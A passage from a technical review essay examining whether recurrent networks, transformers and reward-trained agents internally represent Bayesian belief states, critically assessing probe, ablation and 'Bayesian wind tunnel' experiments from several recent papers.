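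A slightly longer example shows that a transformer can predict optimally without representing the belief in any layer at a given position. If the only sequences are ACDA and BCDB, the network can ignore the first symbol while it processes the C, because D always follows. At the D, it can look back to the first symbol and predict the last one perfectly. The activations at the C don't have to distinguish the two histories, even though they lead to different futures. Since optimal prediction doesn't require a transformer to represent the belief as it goes, Shai and colleagues' finding that one did so on Random-Random-XOR is evidence about what training produces.

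To make their model represent the belief, Hu and colleagues add a second encoder that reads the end of a sequence backwards. Given both the beginning and the end, the model must predict the symbol that follows the beginning and the symbol that precedes the end. They prove that if it does this perfectly, its encoding of the beginning is a belief state. Ordinary next-symbol training does not guarantee this, and neither does training to predict several future symbols separately.

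The objection also does not show that networks must represent the belief linearly, even if they are recurrent. A network could store the belief in a nonlinear form and decode it when needed, and the hand-built transformer for Random-Random-XOR predicts perfectly without representing the belief linearly. Riechers and colleagues overstate their result when they write that networks represent belief geometry whenever they learn to predict well. Their experiments support only the claim that networks trained by gradient descent on these small processes tend to do so.

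The objection concerns what information a predictor needs, while several of the later findings concern how the network arranges that information. For five independent processes, a joint representation in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10 contain the same information and both allow perfect forecasts, so only the experiment could show which one training would produce.

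## Do agents trained by reward represent beliefs or only act as if they did?

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to more reward. Training doesn't give the network correct forecasts to match or show it what it should have remembered. There is still an argument that a network trained on many different tasks will come to act as if it held the ideal belief.

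### The argument from the average

In memory-based meta-learning, a program draws a new task $\theta$ at the start of every episode, for example a bandit with new payoff probabilities, and keeps it hidden. The network's weights stay fixed within the episode, so it can adapt to the task only through its activations. Over many episodes, training adjusts the weights to increase the average return of the policy $\pi$:

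$$J(\pi)=\int p(\theta)\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,\theta,\pi\Big]\,d\theta$$

A Bayes-optimal agent with the prior $p(\theta)$ maximises the same average as training does, but it calculates that average over all the tasks it might be facing, whereas training estimates it by sampling tasks. Ortega and colleagues made this argument in a 2019 theoretical paper, and Mikulik and colleagues tested it.

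Bayesian forecasts match the frequencies of outcomes across training episodes. Suppose the program draws each arm's payoff probability from Beta(1, 1). In 3/5 of the training episodes where an arm has paid out twice and failed once, it will pay out on its next pull. The network cannot tell these episodes apart, so it does best to act as if the chance were 3/5, which is the Bayesian forecast. Training to maximize average return also encourages exploration, because the return includes rewards from the whole episode, and pulling an unfamiliar arm may lower the reward now but raise it later.

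The argument assumes that the network can implement the optimal policy and that training finds it. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument establishes only how well the agent acts. Ortega and colleagues also claimed that the network's memory would track the task's sufficient statistics and update them as Bayes' rule requires. Maximizing average return does not guarantee this, because any memory that leads to the same actions earns the same return.

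### Near-optimal behaviour and a one-way match

Mikulik and colleagues tested both claims on the ten prediction tasks described earlier and on four two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose arms and two with Gaussian rewards. Only the bandits involve training by reward. The networks were LSTMs whose recurrent state had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, while the optimal solutions need between two and four. In preliminary runs, much smaller networks could learn the prediction tasks, but they trained more slowly and less reliably.

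Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of the optimal agents. The networks still behaved well when the researchers extended the episodes from 20 steps to 30. The runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour, as the argument predicts.

The researchers also trained networks without recurrent memory, which saw only a fixed number of recent observations. Short windows greatly reduced performance. With a window as long as the episode, performance almost recovered in some tasks, including those with three symbols, but levelled off below the LSTM's in others. Since these networks carry nothing from one step to the next, those that did well must have computed each output afresh from the observations in their window. Near-optimal behaviour therefore does not require an agent to carry a belief forward.

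In the two-way simulation test, the optimal agents simulated the trained networks well, with low dissimilarity in both states and outputs. The networks did not always simulate the optimal agents, because their outputs from translated states differed noticeably from the optimal ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks' statistics are sufficient but not minimal, like those of the coin network that recorded every flip.

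Successfully mapping a network's states to the optimal agent's states adds less to the behavioural result than it seems to. In the bandit tasks, this map often worked as well for untrained networks as for trained ones, probably because of the reservoir effect. When the map works, the optimal agent's rule turns the translated states into good actions. A trained network also acts well, so its actions agree with these. Any network that acts well and preserves its history would show the same agreement.

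Translating in the reverse direction is more informative, but failures are hard to interpret. To run a network from a translated optimal state, the researchers filled in only the two to four directions of greatest variance and set the rest to their averages. After training, these leading directions held 88% to 97% of the variance, depending on the task. If a network kept part of its running count in the remaining directions, this procedure would erase that part and corrupt the output, even if the network had stored nothing except the counts. The failures are consistent with the networks having extra memories, such as the order of events, but do not prove it.

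Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agent are equivalent "to a large extent". Their definition of equivalence requires success in both directions. Their experiments strongly support equivalence in behaviour but only partly support equivalence inside the network.

### Networks that estimate future reward

Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to estimate value, the expected total future reward. Since the optimal value depends on the history only through the belief, we might expect such a network to store the belief. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst tested this in tasks that included a T-shaped maze (*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, 2022). At the start, the agent sees a sign showing whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and it must remember the sign along a corridor of 50 or 100 cells.

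The researchers estimated the mutual information between the recurrent state and the belief, which is the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. It rose during training. In the shorter maze, where the maximum possible mutual information was 6.67 bits, no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. This alone is weak evidence that the networks represent beliefs, since a state that stored the complete history would also have high mutual information with the belief.

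A better test added hidden variables that drifted at random, emitted noisy readings and had no effect on reward. As training went on, the recurrent state held more information about the belief over the maze and less about the belief over the drifting variables. This continued long after the agent had reached the optimal policy. The reservoir effect cannot explain this selective loss, because an untrained network has received no information about which variables affect reward. An agent trained by reward does not need the part of the belief state that covers the drifting variables, so researchers should not expect to find the full belief state in its network.

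Hennig and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which networks predicted reward but took no actions. They simulated tasks that other researchers had given to mice. A reward follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, but in one version 10% of the rewards never come. In that version, as the wait grows long, an ideal observer becomes steadily more confident that no reward will come. In networks with 50 units, a linear probe explained 67% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs after training, compared with 41% before.

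Networks with only two units predicted reward about as well as a model that used the exact belief, yet a probe recovered beliefs from them much less accurately than from larger networks. The belief in this task has 25 probabilities, but the expected reward is a single weighted sum of them, and a network can track that sum without storing each probability. Hennig and colleagues conclude that a belief-like representation is not necessary for estimating value. Larger networks had more belief-like activity, but part of this trend comes from size alone, because the probe also did better on larger untrained networks.

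Changes in activity over time distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably. After an odour without a reward, the ideal belief returns to its resting point in about 15 steps. Activity in most of the trained networks returned to rest in roughly that time, but the best of the specially initialised untrained networks took about 200 steps.

### Replacing reward with prediction

Another training objective might make a network keep its memory compact even if reward does not. Kuo and colleagues compared two agents on the six classes of task described earlier. The reward-only agent follows a standard design called RL². Its 256 recurrent units feed a bottleneck, a narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers. A small policy network takes the bottleneck's output, chooses the action and estimates future reward. Reward is the only training signal for all of these parts.

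The predictive agent has layers of the same sizes, but its bottleneck encodes a probability distribution $q_t$ over a few latent variables $m_t$. Two further networks use these variables to predict the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and reward $r_{t+1}$, given the action $a_t$. Training adjusts the recurrent layer and the bottleneck to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{m_t\sim q_t}\big[\ln p(o_{t+1}\mid m_t,a_t)+\ln p(r_{t+1}\mid m_t,a_t)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1})$$

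with $\beta=0.01$. The first part rewards accurate forecasts. The KL term penalises changes to the encoded distribution, so a change is worthwhile only if it improves the forecasts enough. This gives the network a reason not to record details that do not help it predict.

The error signal from the policy stops at the bottleneck, so the agent's memory is trained only by prediction, not by reward. The agent still learns to predict rewards, but only as one more observation.

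### The same behaviour with different memories

Both agents came close to the optimal return in the ordinary bandit, the three dynamic bandits, the cart task and all the Tiger tasks except the hardest, but their bottlenecks differed. The table gives the state dissimilarity in hundredths. The error from network to belief is high if the belief is hard to read from the bottleneck. The error from belief to network is high if the bottleneck varies in ways that the belief does not.

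| Task | Network to belief: reward-only | Network to belief: predictive | Belief to network: reward-only | Belief to network: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Dynamic bandit, different payoffs | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Stationary Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
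| Stationary Tiger, accuracy 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In the Tiger tasks, the belief was easier to read from the reward-only agent than from the predictive one, so a researcher using only a probe would have ranked the reward-only agent higher. But in every task, the reward-only agent's bottleneck was harder to predict from the belief, which suggests that it holds other information as well. Bottleneck width cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in both agents.

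Some of the information that the reward-only agent's bottleneck holds beyond the reference belief may be useful. The reference beliefs in the Tiger, oracle and cart tasks leave out the number of steps remaining, which the agent needs to estimate future reward. For example, an agent that has found the target arm in the oracle bandit can expect 25 more points with five pulls left but only 5 with one pull left, before discounting. Its belief is the same in both cases, so its bottleneck must differ between them to support both estimates. The predictive agent's bottleneck doesn't have to differ in this way, because that agent's estimate of future reward does not shape its bottleneck.

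The ordinary bandit avoids this problem because the belief includes the number of pulls of each arm, which add up to the number of steps played. The reverse error there was still 5.38 for the reward-only agent and 0.81 for the predictive one. The predictive agent is therefore probably more compact, but in some of the other tasks the difference may be smaller than the table suggests.

The compactness is also limited to the bottleneck, a summary that the agent computes at each step from its recurrent layer, which carries information between steps. In the ordinary bandit, the reverse error for the recurrent layer was 21.4 in the predictive agent and 11.4 in the reward-only agent. So the predictive agent's policy receives something close to the optimal belief, but its recurrent layer still holds much more information.

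### Where the reward-only agent fails

The reward-only agent fell short of the optimal return in two tasks, the oracle bandit and the dynamic Tiger with a hearing accuracy of 0.7. A figure caption gives the tiger's chance of changing sides as 0.9 per step, but this appears to be a mistake for the 0.1 in the paper's appendix.

In the oracle bandit, the reward-only agent learned to pull the oracle first but did not use the answer consistently, while the predictive agent learned the optimal policy. Kuo and colleagues suggest that poor representation contributed to the reward-only agent's failure, and the high errors in the table fit this explanation. But the failure could also have contributed to the poor representation. If only reward trains the bottleneck and the policy does not use the oracle's answer, nothing trains the bottleneck to pass the answer on.

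The failing agent's recurrent layer still encoded the belief. Mapping that layer to the belief gave an average error of only 0.51, compared with 6.45 for the bottleneck, although the recurrent layer's error varied a lot between runs. The same was true in the hard Tiger task, where the recurrent layer's error was 0.03, lower than the predictive agent's 0.08. A probe on the recurrent layer would therefore have found good beliefs in an agent that acted badly. Together with the successful agents whose bottlenecks were not compact, this shows that the quality of an agent's actions and the quality of its internal beliefs are poor guides to each other.

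The predictive agent had an advantage in the oracle bandit unrelated to compactness. Each pull of an ordinary arm gives a reward of 5 or 1, and an agent can predict which only if it remembers the oracle's answer. Training on prediction therefore directly encourages the agent to remember from the start, even while its policy is still poor. The reward-only agent gets a weaker signal, because remembering helps it only when it also chooses the right arm.

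### Which part of the objective matters?

Kuo and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. In one, removing the KL penalty made the match with the optimal beliefs worse in most tasks. It became much worse in the oracle bandit, where the error from network to belief rose from 0.08 to 24.4, well above the reward-only agent's 6.45. Prediction without the penalty therefore did not produce a good bottleneck in the task where it mattered most.

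The reverse error in that ablation stayed low, at 2.64. A bottleneck that barely changed from one situation to another would produce this combination. Its reverse error would be small because a constant is easy to predict, even though a constant carries no information about beliefs.

In the other ablation, the researchers trained the recurrent layer on the policy's error signal as well as on prediction. This brought no consistent improvement. In the ordinary bandit, the reverse error was 0.73, close to the original predictive agent's 0.81 and far below the reward-only agent's 5.38. A bottleneck trained by reward can therefore still be compact if it is also trained by prediction. In every other task in the table, the reverse error was somewhat higher than without the policy's signal. Many of these increases are small compared with the variation between runs, but one would expect increases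 if estimating future reward requires the bottleneck to record the time left.

Kuo and colleagues attribute the better representations largely to predictive learning. Their ablations support this for the ordinary bandit, but the oracle result shows that the penalty can be equally important. Testing a reward-only agent with a similar penalty on its bottleneck would show whether pressure to compress is enough by itself, or whether the agent also has to predict.

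The researchers also varied the size of the bottleneck in the oracle bandit from 1 to 32 dimensions. With one or two dimensions, both the return and the match with the optimal beliefs were worse, while all larger sizes gave similarly low errors. A few dimensions are enough here, even though each belief consists of ten probabilities, because the comparison uses episodes played by the optimal agent, which pulls the oracle first. The bottleneck therefore has to distinguish only the eleven beliefs that occur in these episodes: complete ignorance and certainty about each of the ten arms.

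### Do better beliefs transfer better?

A compact belief might help an agent in new situations, because it would not depend on accidental details of its training. To test this, Kuo and colleagues trained agents on the dynamic Tiger with an accuracy of 0.7, then ran them at 0.8 without further training. The predictive agent averaged a return of −15.9, which the researchers describe as near-optimal, and the reward-only agent averaged −25.6.

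The large difference in score may not come from better beliefs. An agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would lose 1 point per step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, its return would be −15.7 over 30 steps and −17.4 over 40, the shortest and longest episodes in this task. The predictive agent's score is therefore about what an agent could get by ignoring the growls. The reward-only agent could have scored so much lower only by opening doors and meeting the tiger.

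Even an exact copy of the ideal belief from training would be incorrect in the new environment. At an accuracy of 0.7, a growl multiplies the odds by about 2.3, whereas at 0.8 it should multiply them by 4. An agent that kept the old update would underrate the evidence and open doors less often, but it would lose little reward if the best policy rarely opens one. The same concern applies to the hard Tiger task, where the belief can barely rise high enough to make opening a door worthwhile. An agent could do fairly well there just by being cautious.

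A second transfer experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers first trained both agents on oracle bandits where the target was always one of arms 1 to 5, then on bandits where it was one of arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new version significantly faster. However, only the predictive agent had mastered the original task, so the experiment does not show whether it learned faster because it had a compact belief or because it started with a better policy.

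### Beliefs or value gradients?

*Echo of Bayes* (2025) also examines recurrent networks whose designers help them learn what to remember without specifying what that should be. In two environments where the experimenters knew the hidden state and the agent did not, probes on the networks' recurrent states reconstructed belief distributions close to the true ones. The paper's hypothesis is that the learned memories carry out approximate Bayesian inference. The reconstructions are consistent with this, but probes could also accurately reconstruct beliefs from the agents trained only on reward in the Tiger tasks, even though those agents' internal states held much other information.

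Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose a different account of what an agent's memory holds. They consider continuous control, such as keeping a robot upright, where the agent tries to minimise a cost. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest future cost that an agent can achieve from the physical state $x$. Its gradient, $\lambda=\nabla_x V$, measures how much that cost would rise if each component of $x$ increased slightly. Engineers call $\lambda$ the co-state. If $x$ changes at the rate $f(x)+g(x)u$ under the action $u$, and the action itself costs $\tfrac12u^\top Ru$, the best action is

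$$u^*=-R^{-1}g(x)^\top\lambda$$

According to this account, a recurrent agent need not store a full belief, because its action depends only on the part of the belief that determines the value gradient. The networks that Lambrechts and colleagues studied dropped entire variables that had no effect on reward. A network that stored only the value gradient could also drop details of the relevant variables.

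Leeftink and colleagues prove that a class of recurrent networks can carry the co-state exactly if the agent observes the full state and the weights are right. The class includes several modern designs but not the LSTM. The proof does not show that training finds these weights, so the researchers trained six types of network to bring a simulated nerve cell to rest from partial measurements of its voltage. They computed the optimal states and co-states numerically and used linear probes to look for both in the networks.

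The co-state is itself a function of the physical state, so the probe results need a baseline. A linear map from the true state to the co-state gave an $R^2$ of 0.87 along the optimal trajectories, so a network that only tracked the state could score about that well. Among the six network types trained by reward alone, only S6 clearly exceeded its baseline, with an $R^2$ of 0.91. The LSTM fell well short, at 0.73. In all six, the probe recovered the physical state better than the co-state, so these networks seemed to represent the state more than the gradient of value.

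The researchers then added a training term that pulled the network's state towards an estimated value gradient. Five of the six types now clearly exceeded the baseline, and a similar term improved the average return in two tasks with simulated humanoid robots. These results show that value gradients are useful as a training target, but not that agents normally learn them from reward. Leeftink and colleagues report that most of their networks did not. A network could also exceed the baseline by storing nonlinear functions of the physical state, so exceeding it is not conclusive evidence that a network represents value gradients.

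The account also fits some kinds of uncertainty better than others. Its exact result for partial observability concerns linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In these systems, the agent's actions do not affect how uncertain it is about the state, so it never has to give up reward for information. In Tiger and the oracle bandit, the main difficulty is deciding when to give up reward for information. To decide well, the agent must register its own uncertainty, so a value gradient at the most likely state would not be enough.

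Leeftink and colleagues call the two readings "nested rather than opposed", because the belief determines the value gradient. In the linear case, the two can be impossible to tell apart. The ideal belief is a Gaussian whose spread settles to a constant, so the agent only has to store its mean $\hat x$. The value gradient is $P\hat x$, where $P$ is a fixed matrix that depends on the dynamics and the costs. If $P$ is invertible, a linear probe that can recover the mean can recover the value gradient equally well, and vice versa.

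With a single variable and $P=2$, for example, one agent could store an estimate of 3 and multiply it by −2 to get its action, while another could store a value gradient of 6 and multiply it by −1. Both would choose −6, and their actions would match in every other situation too. Optimal behaviour therefore does not determine the form of the representation, even when a network stores only what it needs to act.

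## Do outputs that match Bayes' rule show Bayesian computation inside?

Small transformers can reproduce exact Bayesian forecasts to within a few thousandths of a bit on problems they have never seen. Agarwal and colleagues, who obtained some of the closest matches, conclude that attention carries out Bayesian inference "by geometric design". But what we can infer from these matches about the computation inside a network depends on which other methods would have produced the same outputs, and in one of the main tasks, a very simple rule does.

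### The wind tunnel

A Bayesian wind tunnel is a prediction task whose posterior has an exact formula and which has far too many possible solutions to memorise. In the bijection task, a program draws a random code that assigns a different output to each of $V$ symbols. The network receives input–output pairs one at a time and must predict the output for each new input. With 20 symbols, there would be 20!, or about $2.4\times10^{18}$, possible codes. Agarwal and colleagues trained their network for 150,000 steps on batches of 64 new codes, so training could have covered about four in every trillion of these codes.

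They then compare the network's uncertainty with the correct uncertainty at every position in the sequence. They measure uncertainty as entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is zero when the forecast is certain and $\log_2 m$ when $m$ outputs are equally likely. Across 2,000 new codes, the entropy of a transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average.

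Equal entropies do not guarantee equal forecasts. The distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) have the same entropy but favour opposite outcomes. For the bijection task, the researchers therefore also report a KL divergence below 0.01 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) and a total variation below 3%. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

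$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$$

A divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation of up to 7.1%, so the two figures are compatible. However, the divergence as stated, from the network to the Bayesian forecast, would be infinite. The forecast gives outputs already used a probability of exactly zero, but a transformer still gives them some probability. Presumably the researchers used the opposite direction or replaced the zeros with small numbers.

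### Why training aims at the Bayesian forecast

A close match should not surprise anyone, because the Bayesian forecast is what the training loss asks for. Let $c$ be everything the network has seen so far, $y$ the next output and $\theta$ the hidden task, such as the code. Among all training sequences that begin with $c$, the next output is $y$ with frequency

$$p(y\mid c)=\int p(y\mid c,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid c)\,d\theta$$

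This is the Bayesian forecast: the forecast for each task, averaged over the posterior. If the network forecasts $q$ instead, its expected cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\ln q(y\mid c)=-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\ln p(y\mid c)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is never negative and is zero only if $q=p$, so the Bayesian forecast is the unique optimum.

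The proof constrains only the outputs, so a close match shows that the architecture could express the right function and that training found it.

### Exclusion gives the same answer

In the bijection task, the right function is simple. After $k-1$ different inputs, $(V-k+1)!$ codes still fit the data. Suppose the next input is new. Each unused output is correct in $(V-k)!$ of those codes, so its probability is

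$$\frac{(V-k)!}{(V-k+1)!}=\frac{1}{V-k+1}$$

When the task is to infer a random one-to-one mapping from example pairs, a network can match Bayes' rule exactly by ruling out outputs it has already seen and treating the rest as equally likely for a new input. If an input repeats, the network only needs to copy its earlier output. For example, with four symbols, after the pairs 1→3 and 2→1, both this rule and Bayes' rule give outputs 2 and 4 a probability of one half each for input 3.

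The exclusion rule is correct Bayesian prediction for this task, yet it needs no representation of the codes, no prior and no step that weighs hypotheses by their likelihood. The huge number of codes rules out a lookup table but not this short rule. The stepwise fall in entropy that Agarwal and colleagues show for individual sequences doesn't rule it out either, because the rule produces the same steps.

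### Tracking a hidden state

The HMM task is harder to solve with a shortcut. Every sequence comes from a new HMM with five hidden states, and the network must track a state that changes at random. Twenty symbols are too few to infer the probability tables of an unknown HMM, so the network can match a posterior that assumes known tables only if its input includes them. Renumbering the hidden states did not change the network's accuracy.

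Agarwal and colleagues trained on sequences of 20 steps and tested on longer ones. They also trained a variant without attention in its top two layers, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers with neither attention nor recurrence. The table gives the average entropy error in bits.

| Network | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
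| Transformer without late attention | 0.00157 | 0.555 | 1.79 |
| MLP | 0.409 | – | 0.402 |

The researchers report that the full transformer's error grows smoothly past step 20 and take this as strong evidence that it learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position, but the average errors suggest otherwise. A transformer's output at one step does not depend on later steps, so its error over the first 20 steps should be about the same in a longer test. On that assumption, an average of 0.0125 over 30 steps implies an average of about 0.037 over steps 21 to 30, roughly 500 times the earlier level. The average over steps 31 to 50 is then about 0.053. Most of the increase therefore comes soon after the training length, and there is no reason to expect an algorithm that applies the same update at every step to get worse there. In most HMMs, the influence of earlier states also fades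 over time, so small errors in a recursive update would tend to fade too. Still, an error of 0.05 bits is far below the MLP's, so much of what the transformer learned does carry over to longer sequences.

At the training length, the variant without late attention was wrong by less than two thousandths of a bit, which would count as a near-perfect match in most of these tasks. At 50 steps, its average error was 1.79 bits, when the largest possible entropy over five states is 2.32 bits. The network was not using a general rule for updating beliefs, and its outputs over the first 20 steps gave little sign of that.

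### Did training supply the belief?

Agarwal and colleagues describe the HMM network's training target in two ways, as the next symbol and as the posterior over hidden states. The difference matters because a belief inside the network is emergent only if the network was not trained to output it.

The measurements suggest that the network's outputs are probabilities of hidden states rather than forecasts of the next symbol. A belief about states and a forecast of symbols usually have different entropies. For example, an observer certain of the state has a belief with zero entropy, but if that state emits five symbols equally often, the forecast has an entropy of 2.32 bits. The paper's reference curve comes from the forward algorithm's posterior and dips when a symbol identifies the state. To match that curve to within 0.000075 bits, a network's outputs would have to be probabilities of states.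 The network could not learn from symbols alone which output stands for which state.

On this reading, the experiment shows that a transformer can learn to infer the hidden states of HMMs it wasn't trained on, but not that next-symbol training produces beliefs. The experiments on Mess3 and Random-Random-XOR are better evidence for the second claim, because those networks were never trained to predict hidden states.

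### Transformers, Mamba, LSTMs and MLPs

The last two tasks were linear regression and associative recall. In the first, a transformer with 857,000 parameters had to infer the regression weights from examples. Its forecasts had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact ones, compared with 0.22 for an MLP. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.034 nats still allows a total variation distance of up to 13%. In associative recall, the network saw 64 pairs of cues and targets and had to return the target for a given cue. The answer is certain, so this task tests retrieval rather than the weighing of evidence.

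Agarwal and colleagues compared four architectures of similar size. Mamba is a recurrent network in which the latest input controls what the state keeps and drops.

| Architecture | Bijection error (bits) | HMM error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

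The researchers explain the pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying a belief through random changes of state, and retrieving an item by its content. In their account, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, LSTMs have only the first, and MLPs have none. But they test each ability with only one task, so the explanation largely restates the results in the table. It would be more convincing if it predicted how the architectures rank on a new task.

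Some of the entries also depend heavily on training. The transformer's HMM error here is 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the other transformer the researchers trained on the same task, although both have about 2.7 million parameters. Mamba's error is lower than the first transformer's but much higher than the second's, so the comparison does not establish that Mamba is better at tracking hidden states.

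The LSTM may have failed in the wind tunnel at using the tables rather than at carrying beliefs in general. Riechers and colleagues recovered accurate belief geometry from LSTMs that each learned a single fixed process. In the wind tunnel, by contrast, the tables change with every sequence, and the LSTM must store them and combine them with a changing belief. The wind tunnel paper is inconsistent about the MLP, stating both that it received the whole sequence at once and that it processed each position independently. If the second description is right, the MLP could not have succeeded at any of these tasks.

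### The evidence from inside the wind tunnel

Agarwal and colleagues found that, in the bijection task, removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and removing one particular attention head in the first layer was exceptionally damaging. These ablations show that the network needs these parts, but they don't identify its algorithm, because a network accurate to within a few thousandths of a bit would probably become less accurate after losing a layer, whatever it computed.

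The researchers also examined the keys, the vectors that attention uses to decide which positions to read. The keys for different inputs were closer to perpendicular than random vectors, with an average cosine of 0.052, compared with 0.082 for the random vectors. They interpret the keys as a frame for hypotheses, but each key stands for an input symbol, and a hypothesis in this task is an entire code. Well-separated keys would help a network find an earlier occurrence of the same input, which the copying part of the simple rule also requires.

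Their most striking picture shows the outputs of attention arranged along a smooth curve, ordered by the entropy of the posterior. In the bijection task, the entropy for a new input is $\log_2(V-k+1)$, which depends only on how many pairs came before, so a network that merely counted pairs could produce such a curve. Entropy also leaves out most of the belief, since it gives only the number of outputs still possible, not which ones they are. The linear probes showed that the feedforward layers did most to make entropy readable, but not whether those layers held the full posterior.

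In the HMM task, Mamba's final layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, grouped by which state was most probable. If the training targets were hidden states, we would expect similar clusters just before the output of any successful classifier.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, offer an explanation of how such structures arise. For a single attention head, let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, and $s_{ij}$ the score that sets it. They show that the loss $L$ changes with the score as

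$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}=\alpha_{ij}\Big(b_{ij}-\sum_k\alpha_{ik}b_{ik}\Big)$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the rate at which extra attention to $j$ would raise the loss. Training thus moves attention towards positions that reduce the loss more than average, while the vectors at those positions adapt to whatever reads them. The researchers liken this to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data to groups and updating the groups, but they present the likeness as an interpretation and not a theorem. The derivation is general. It would hold equally for a transformer learning to copy text, so it cannot explain why the result should be Bayesian inference in particular.

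A third paper in the series, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), reports a similar axis ordered by entropy in production language models. It does not claim that these models compute true posteriors for natural language.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

Exclusion is no longer enough if the network must also work out what kind of code it faces. In July 2026, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, built tasks of this sort. Before each sequence, a program chooses with equal probability between two classes of code on the numbers 0 to 15. One contains all 16! bijections. The other contains only the 16 rotations, which add a fixed number to every input and wrap round after 15. After $k$ pairs that fit a rotation, the probability of the rotation class is

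$$P(\text{rotation}\mid D_k)=\frac{1/n}{1/n+(n-k)!/n!}$$

with $n=16$. The first pair fits some rotation in any case, so the probability stays at 1/2. A rotation guarantees the second output, whereas a random bijection produces it with probability 1/15, so a second fitting pair raises the probability to 15/16. After a third it is 0.995. The correct forecast then has an entropy of about 0.06 bits, while a network that only excluded used outputs would still be at 3.7.

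A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the correct entropy on average, and one with 152 million came within 0.005 bits. Both had learned more than exclusion. For example, when a pair contradicted the rotation, the smaller network's entropy jumped within one step, as it should.

The success depended on the symbols keeping their meaning, whereas renaming them would not affect an ideal Bayesian. When Dalal and colleagues randomly renamed the numbers in every sequence and gave the new order in a header, the error was 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million parameters reduced it only slightly, to 1.17 bits. With a random renaming that stayed fixed throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits. The difficulty lay in using the translated symbols. A separate network learned to translate a symbol with the header perfectly, but another that had to translate and then add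 reached only 18.6% accuracy, against 6.25% for guessing.

Networks did succeed with changing names when the rule needed no arithmetic. An involution is a code that swaps symbols in pairs, so if 3 becomes 9, 9 becomes 3. When the network chose between involutions and all bijections, its error was 0.011 bits with ordinary numbers and 0.009 bits with changing names. When it chose between involutions and codes made of three-step cycles, neither of which contains the other, its error was about 0.077 bits with both ordinary numbers and changing names. The network's implied probability for the class was off by only about 0.001.

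A shortcut could again account for much of this. When an earlier output appears as an input, a network could answer with the input that had produced it, if doing so had worked the last time. One success raises the correct probability of an involution to about 0.95. In the comparison with three-step cycles, a single such test determines the class, so an accurate class probability is easy to achieve. The tests also came at regular places in each sequence, and Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a random order would be needed to rule out a trick based on position. They leave probing for the class and ablating attention heads to future work.

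### When a mismatch misleads

Dalal and colleagues read the network's belief about the class from its output. If $y^*$ is the output that the rotation predicts and $m$ outputs remain unused, the estimate is

$$\hat P(\text{rotation})=\frac{q(y^*)-1/m}{1-1/m}$$

This assumes that a network that recognises a rotation can also calculate the rotation's next output. A network that identified the class but could not do the addition would spread its forecast evenly and score zero. The failure with renamed symbols therefore does not prove that the network lacked a belief about the class.

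The problem is worse for polynomials. Every network that had to distinguish polynomial rules on 17 numbers from bijections failed, with errors of 1.05 to 1.42 bits, even for rules of the form $ax+b$. A quadratic on 17 numbers produces eight of its nine possible outputs twice, so the first repeated output shows, without any algebra, that the code is not a bijection. A network might well identify the class without being able to solve for the coefficients, but only a probe could show whether it does. The researchers did not use the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning on rotations, so the failure may also be due to training.

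The comparison with language models is also hard to interpret. Five models from 2024 and 2025 were given a few pairs and told only that the code was a bijection. The lowest error in entropy was 0.55 bits, about 50 times that of the small transformer. But the reference assumes that half of all codes are involutions, and the language models were not told this. A perfect Bayesian that started with a 1% prior on involutions would reach only about 15% on the evidence that takes the reference from 50% to 95%. The gap therefore reflects a difference in priors as well as any faults in updating.

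### Tests away from the training data

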